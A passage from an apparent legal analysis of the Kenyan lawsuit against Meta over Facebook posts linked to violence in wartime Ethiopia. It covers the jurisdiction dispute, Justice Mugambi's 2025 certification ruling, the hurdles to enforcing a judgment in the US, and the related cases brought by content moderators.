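The opposing argument is that a platform can't carry posts without ranking them. There are more posts than anyone can read, so something has to come first, and even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. A platform held responsible for everything it ranked would therefore be responsible for everything it carried, and the easiest way to protect itself would be to bury any post that mentioned killing. In wartime Ethiopia, such posts included warnings, appeals for help and reports of massacres. Software that automatically demotes incitement could easily have demoted Fisseha's own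 reports too.

Zuckerberg put the objection in political terms in January 2025, when he promised to resist governments that were "going after American companies and pushing to censor more". In *African workers are taking on Meta and the world should pay attention*, the petitioners' counsel quotes this and replies that Kenyans have a constitution too. Zuckerberg's remark is self-serving, but the danger to lawful speech is real, and some on the petitioners' side take it seriously. Article 19, a free-expression group, told the High Court of Kenya that a ruling either way would affect the speech of millions of people in Kenya.

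The court could avoid much of the problem by adopting a narrower rule that holds Meta liable only for unlawful posts it knew about and failed to remove within a reasonable time. This would cover Abrham's reports without making Meta liable for every post on Facebook. For the algorithm, the court could prefer measures that apply regardless of a post's content, such as a limit on resharing during a crisis, which reduced harm in Facebook's own tests. Such a limit would also slow the spread of peaceful posts, but nobody would have to decide which posts were peaceful.

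### How American law compares

Suing in Kenya lets the petitioners avoid a defence available to American platforms under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Rohingya refugees who sued Meta in California in December 2021, over Facebook's part in the violence against them in Myanmar, anticipated this defence and asked the court to apply Burmese law if Meta relied on it.

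Other plaintiffs have made more progress by challenging the design of platforms instead of particular posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child, according to Jones and Stempel of Reuters. Both companies said they would appeal.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay American states up to about $18 billion over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children and misled the public about the risks. Twenty-nine states had also accused it of breaking a federal law on children's privacy. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that up to $17.1 billion was for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion was for Texas. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and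 the main agreement still needed a judge's approval.

Some of the settlement's terms resemble what the petitioners want. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must offer teenagers a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm, answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours and give an independent auditor wide access to information. After this, Meta would find it hard to argue that a court can't supervise its feed or its handling of reports.

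But Meta consented to these terms, which protect minors from overuse and do not protect adults from incitement. Meta may also keep its personalised recommendations. The agreement sets no standard of care outside the participating jurisdictions, as JURIST points out, so in Nairobi it is evidence only of what Meta can do. Nighat Dad, a member of the Oversight Board writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Meta Owes the Rest of the World Its Teen Protections* (Dad, 2026) that Meta owes children elsewhere the same protections. This is close to the petitioners' argument about war.

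### Could the petitioners enforce a judgment?

Meta has told the High Court that Kenya is the wrong place to seek changes to its algorithm and moderation, because nobody there can carry them out. A Kenyan court with authority over Meta could still order it to act abroad. If Meta refused, the court could pursue its assets in Kenya. The petitioners say that Meta sells advertising and pays tax there, so the court might be able to seize money that Kenyan advertisers owe it, but that money is probably far less than KSh 300 billion.

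The petitioners would have to seek the rest in the United States, which has no treaty with Kenya on enforcing judgments. State law governs enforcement there. In California, where Meta has its headquarters, a statute requires courts to recognise foreign money judgments unless an exception applies, and Meta could invoke several. The statute excludes fines and penalties, and the fund, a round sum fixed before any victim has proved a loss, looks rather like a penalty. A judge may also refuse recognition if the judgment offends public policy, or if the lawsuit broke an agreement to litigate elsewhere, so Meta could use the forum-selection clause in Facebook's terms again. The SPEECH Act, a federal law of 2010, restricts the enforcement of foreign defamation judgments, including those that conflict with Section 230. The petitioners aren't suing for defamation, but they complain of false accusations,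 so Meta would probably argue that the Act applies. Damages that a Kenyan court had assessed for a particular person would be easier to enforce than an order for the fund.

An order to change the algorithm would have less chance of being enforced than either, because California's statute covers only money judgments. In 2017, in *Google v. Equustek*, a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to block enforcement of a Canadian order that Google remove a seller's websites from its search results worldwide. The case is a weaker precedent because Equustek, the Canadian company that had won the order, didn't contest the American case. Meta could still use the same argument against an order about ranking. The Kenyan court could limit its order to what people in Kenya see, and Meta might then comply to protect its business there, but Facebook would go on ranking posts in Ethiopia as before.

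## Can a Kenyan court try an American company over harm in Ethiopia?

A Kenyan court must decide that it has jurisdiction over Meta before anyone can enforce a judgment against the company. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi of the High Court refused to end the case early. He thought it deserved a full hearing, mainly because people in Nairobi had been reviewing Facebook posts, but he left the limits of the court's jurisdiction to a larger bench. Meta has appealed, so nearly four years after filing, the petitioners still can't be sure of a trial.

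### Serving Meta, and Meta's change of mind

In Kenya, a claimant needs a judge's permission to serve court papers on a defendant abroad. Nothias reports in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that in April 2023 the High Court, after failing to establish a location for Meta in Kenya, allowed the petitioners to serve the company in California. A foreign company served this way can still argue that the court has no authority over it.

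At first Meta seemed willing to have the case heard. The petitioners had filed an application for certification with their petition. Certification is a judge's finding, under Article 165(4) of the constitution, that a case raises a substantial question of law. The Chief Justice then assigns an odd number of judges, at least three, to hear the case. On 31 July 2023 Meta filed grounds supporting the application. On 18 September it asked the court to strike out the petition, that is, to end it before trial as hopeless or an abuse of the court's process. On 15 November, through a different law firm, it withdrew its support for certification.

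The High Court of Kenya records no reason for the withdrawal. But it is awkward to argue both that a petition is hopeless and that it is important enough for three judges. The Law Society of Kenya objected that a party can't take contradictory positions in the same proceedings, and the Katiba Institute pointed out that Meta itself had called the petitioners' legal theory unprecedented.

### Did the wrong happen in Kenya?

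In an affidavit, Emma Pagan, an associate general counsel at Meta, objected mainly that Kenya's constitution has no force outside Kenya. The events took place in Ethiopia, and Abrham and Fisseha are Ethiopian citizens who opened their Facebook accounts while living there. Fisseha works in Kenya, but Pagan said his allegations concerned only Ethiopia.

The petitioners answer that the wrong was a failure to take down posts, which occurred in Nairobi even though the professor died in Bahir Dar. If a factory in Nairobi shipped poisoned flour to Ethiopia, a Kenyan court might still have authority over the factory even though the victims ate the flour abroad. The comparison holds only if the moderators in Nairobi made the decision about Abrham's reports. Fisseha's claim doesn't depend on it, since he was in Kenya when people threatened him.

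Nationality is a weaker objection, because Article 22 of the constitution lets any person bring a claim under the Bill of Rights. Interested parties cited decisions that applied those rights to foreigners. But those decisions came from disputes between foreigners and Kenya's government, so they don't help much in a case where a man in Minnesota is suing a company in California.

Meta objected that the Katiba Institute lacked evidence from Kenya. The Kenya Human Rights Commission replied with two Kenyan examples of inciting posts, one of them by a member of parliament in 2021. It said both had appeared on Facebook while the Nairobi office was still moderating. These examples show at most that the office missed inciting posts in Kenya too. To prove discrimination, the institute would need to compare Kenya with somewhere else.

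Meta claimed to have no presence in Kenya. In response, the petitioners cited its advertising business there and a labour court that had treated the moderators as Meta's employees. The Law Society told the court that Meta had a registered office in Nairobi, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that papers were served in California.

Meta's argument that its contractor stopped work in March 2023 has little force against a claim about October 2021. If this argument succeeded, a company could escape a lawsuit by closing an office after the harm was done. It has more force against the orders the petitioners want for the future because, according to Meta, Nairobi no longer has any Facebook moderators for a court to regulate. Meta also objected that nobody in Kenya could carry out such orders. The petitioners' lawyers replied that the High Court had authority to grant them, and Mugambi did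 not discuss the point in his reasons.

### Is it really a dispute about a contract?

Meta's remaining arguments rely on Facebook's terms of service, which every user must accept. Under the doctrine of constitutional avoidance, a court should not decide a constitutional question if it can settle the dispute on another legal ground. Meta says the court can settle this dispute under contract law.

The petitioners reply that they don't allege a breach of the terms, that the terms don't cover what the algorithm does, and that contract law could not provide the remedies they seek. They also cite a 2022 High Court decision that lists exceptions to the doctrine, including cases where no ordinary relief is apparent. The petitioners seem right about contract, particularly for the professor, who had no contract with Facebook. But Meta could have made a better argument from negligence, which resembles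 the petitioners' own claim about the right to life and does not require the victim to have been a user.

The terms also contain a forum-selection clause, which Meta says required the petitioners to sue in the federal court for the Northern District of California or a state court in San Mateo County. The petitioners answer that the clause covers contractual disputes and that only Kenya's High Court can decide whether someone has violated the Kenyan Bill of Rights. Lawyers for the Kenya Human Rights Commission argued that the terms apply to claims about a person's own use of Facebook, while this case concerns what other users posted. This argument, too, is strongest for the claim about the professor. Abrham used Facebook's reporting function, so a judge could more easily treat his complaint about the unanswered reports as a dispute over the service.

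Meta asked the judge to strike out the whole petition or, failing that, the claims of Abrham and the Katiba Institute, which would have left only Fisseha's. Meta probably singled out those two because Facebook's terms let consumers sue in the country where they live. Fisseha lives in Kenya, but Abrham does not, and the institute is not a consumer.

### What Justice Mugambi decided

On 3 April 2025 Mugambi dismissed Meta's application and certified the petition for a larger bench. The standard he applied favoured the petitioners. Kenyan judges call striking out a claim "draconian" and do it only as a last resort. Under a line of cases going back to *D.T. Dobie v Muchina* in 1982, a claim should go to trial unless it is so weak that no amendment could save it. Mugambi quoted the Court of Appeal's statement that a plaintiff may pursue a claim "however implausible and however improbable his chances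 of success".

He also thought Meta had raised its objections in the wrong way. A party can object to jurisdiction as a pure question of law, but it must then accept the other side's facts for the sake of argument. Meta instead relied on its own factual claims, such as having no presence in Kenya, which the petitioners disputed. Mugambi did not decide whose account was correct.

Mugambi explained why the court had jurisdiction in a single paragraph. He wrote that the petition raised concerns about "acts or omissions that may have been made" by moderators in Kenya and that may affect human rights elsewhere. In his view, the High Court could hear these concerns under its power to decide claims under the Bill of Rights. His use of "may" left open whether anyone in Nairobi had mishandled the posts about the professor; he found only that a Kenyan court could consider the accusation. If evidence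 at trial showed that staff in Dublin or California had decided to leave the posts up, Meta could argue that this reason for jurisdiction no longer applied.

The same paragraph leaves out the algorithm. The petitioners had argued that this part of their case had a separate connection to Kenya, because Facebook recommends hateful posts to users there. Mugambi recorded this argument without ruling on it. The moderation claim therefore has a stronger basis for being heard in Kenya than the ranking claim, although he let both go ahead.

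To certify the case, he had to find that it mattered beyond the parties, that the law was uncertain, and that the petitioners had identified a question about the Bill of Rights or the interpretation of the constitution. He certified three questions:

- how far social media platforms, as intermediaries, should answer for human rights violations that result from their use of artificial intelligence;
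- whether there is intentional algorithmic bias, and discriminatory artificial intelligence, for different regions of the world;
- what jurisdiction the High Court has over digital decisions made in Kenya that affect human rights in other countries, "and the vice-versa".

The question about bias is odd because whether Meta intended to treat regions differently is mostly a matter of fact. The question is also narrower than the petitioners' case, since Kenya's constitution prohibits indirect discrimination too. The bench would do better to drop the word "intentional" from it.

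Mugambi held that the court could hear a complaint about moderators in Kenya whose work affected people abroad, then asked a larger bench what jurisdiction the court has over such complaints. The ruling and the question overlap. The most sensible reading is that the court has enough authority to start a trial and that the bench will decide how far this authority extends. The "vice-versa" in the question would cover decisions made abroad that affect people in Kenya, so the bench can also consider the connection to the algorithm, which Mugambi passed over.

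Much of the coverage reported the April 2025 result accurately but made it sound more final than it was. Reuters' *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025) attributed the news to a plaintiff, but its headline presented the matter as settled. Amnesty International welcomed a ruling that the court "has jurisdiction". Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's case summary, *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), described the ruling the same way, though it added that the judge would not dismiss the claims on disputed facts. The petitioners themselves had argued that the larger bench should decide jurisdiction on all the evidence.

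Mugambi's treatment of the forum-selection clause is the weakest part of his ruling. He described the clause in half a sentence and referred to a federal court of "Northern Delaware", which doesn't exist. He then held that constitutional avoidance did not remove his jurisdiction, and made no separate finding about the clause. Rejecting the avoidance argument, which is about which law a judge should apply, did not settle whether the clause required a different court to hear the case.

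Kenyan courts normally enforce such clauses unless there is a strong reason not to. The petitioners may have one in the Supreme Court's decision about the beer distributor, which interested parties cited. The judges wrote that a court can't "turn a blind eye" to alleged constitutional breaches in order to respect the parties' agreement. But that case concerned a Kenyan business and an arbitration agreement, so a court would have to extend the decision to a claimant in America and a clause that names American courts. Mugambi did not try to do this, which gives Meta one of its better grounds of appeal, at least against Abrham.

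### The moderators' cases

Kenyan judges had already heard many of these arguments in two lawsuits by former Facebook moderators. Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate mental health support. In March 2023 other moderators, who eventually numbered more than 180, brought a second case, *Arendse and others*, over the loss of their jobs. They say the redundancies were a sham and that Meta told Majorel, its next contractor, not to hire anyone from Sama. Both cases are in the Employment and Labour Relations Court, a specialised court of the same rank as the High Court. Nothias mistakenly calls the Ethiopia petition *Arendse*, so searches under that name can lead to the wrong case.

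Meta tried to leave both lawsuits at the start and failed. Nothias writes that Meta's extensive business in Kenya persuaded Justice Jacob Gakeri to keep the company in Motaung's case in February 2023. The passages quoted in the Court of Appeal of Kenya's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) suggest instead that Gakeri only thought it fair to give Motaung a chance to obtain permission to serve Meta abroad. Meta's lawyer told the appeal judges that Gakeri had seen no evidence of Meta trading in Kenya.

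In the second case, a judge ruled in April 2023 that whether the alleged violations happened in physical or virtual space within the court's jurisdiction did not matter. On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenges in both cases and found that the labour court had been right to intervene.

Four days later the High Court heard the arguments about jurisdiction in the Ethiopian case. The Katiba Institute had already cited Gakeri's view that it was premature to remove Meta from a lawsuit while weighty issues were unresolved. The Law Society had cited the Court of Appeal's July 2023 ruling that foreign companies are not exempt from the constitution. These decisions must have made Meta's position look less plausible, but Mugambi relied instead on the general cases about striking out.

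The moderators also have a simpler connection to Kenya, because they worked in Nairobi and much of the harm they describe happened there. The labour court hears such disputes, and the main question before it is whether Meta was their employer when their contracts were with Sama. The petitioners in the Ethiopian case can win without showing that anyone was Meta's employee, but they have to explain why a failure in Nairobi makes Meta answerable in Kenya for a killing by strangers in Bahir Dar.

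Mercy Mutemi, who represents the moderators as well as Abrham and Fisseha, relied on this difference in Motaung's appeal. She cited a decision that a Kenyan court acts outside its territory only if the violations happened outside it, and said that Sama had brought Motaung to Kenya to do the work. The same reasoning helps Fisseha, but it helps Abrham only if the court regards the failure to remove the posts, rather than the killing, as the violation. Mutemi takes that view in her explanation of the 2025 ruling, quoted by CIVICUS, where she says the court had jurisdiction because the moderation decisions originated in Kenya.

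Another of her arguments could help with the claims about the algorithm. She cited a 2017 Australian decision about the American video game company Valve to show that a foreign company can carry on business in a country through its online customers. If a Kenyan court accepted this, Meta would count as present in Kenya whether or not it had moderators there. The court would still have to decide which harms that presence allows it to judge.

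### The government's interest in outsourcing

The moderators' success also had political consequences. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The main evidence is the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024. The Kenyan news site Hapa Kenya (2025) reports that tech workers have challenged the bill in the High Court. The workers say that Meta and Sama lobbied for protection after losing the appeal in September 2024, and that the Senate passed the bill unconstitutionally.

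The workers also point to a public address on 9 December 2024 in which President William Ruto complained that an outsourcing company had been dragged through the courts, and said a change in the law would prevent this in future. Ruto presents outsourcing as a source of work for young Kenyans. This is a serious concern because youth unemployment is high, and foreign companies may well avoid a country where they expect lawsuits over their contractors. It justifies making clear who owes what to the workers, but is a poor reason to leave them with nobody to sue.

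Even if the bill became law, it would probably not end *Meareg v Meta*. The workers describe it as a shield against claims like theirs, and Abrham and Fisseha are not suing as workers. An ordinary statute also can't take away rights that the constitution guarantees. But a rule separating a contractor's conduct from its client's could still weaken the petitioners' case, because their argument for jurisdiction depends on attributing the actions of Sama's reviewers to Meta.

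The state doesn't have a single position either. Two of the seven interested parties, the National Cohesion and Integration Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, are public bodies, and the cohesion commission has raised concerns about harmful content on Facebook. But neither had a response in the court file when Mugambi ruled, though that may only be a filing problem.

### Where the case stands

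Meta appealed Mugambi's ruling to the Court of Appeal. Foxglove's *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* mentions a hearing in Nairobi the day before and expects a result "in the coming months". Its count of days since the filing dates it to about July 2026. Foxglove doesn't name the court, but the context suggests that the hearing was for this appeal. No report of a decision had appeared by mid-November.

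If the appeal fails, the larger bench can hear the case and reconsider jurisdiction with fuller evidence. If it succeeds completely, the petition ends unless the Supreme Court revives it. The judges could also accept Meta's fallback argument and keep only Fisseha's claim, and the petition would continue without the professor's son. I think Meta is more likely to lose than to win outright, because appeal courts seldom interfere with a judge's discretion to let a case go to trial, and Meta's similar appeals against the moderators failed.

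The High Court is continuing with the case while the appeal is pending. It set a hearing for 12 November 2026 on the petitioners' application to add new evidence, which Meta opposes, as Gathimba reported the day before the hearing. Neither the evidence nor the outcome of the hearing has become public. Several important sources appeared after the petition, including Amnesty International's report and the public archive of Frances Haugen's documents, both in October 2023, so the petitioners would have good reason to update their case. No judges have been announced for the larger bench, more than nineteen months after Mugambi sent the case to the Chief Justice.

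The moderators' experience suggests that even a final victory on jurisdiction may not bring a quick trial. After the Court of Appeal ruled for them, Meta went to the Supreme Court and asked the labour court to suspend one of the cases in the meantime. Justice Mathews Nduma refused, according to Mwananchi, a Tanzanian newspaper. But in February 2026, seventeen months after the appeal decision, the labour court postponed rulings in both cases and delayed the trial again, Capital News reported.
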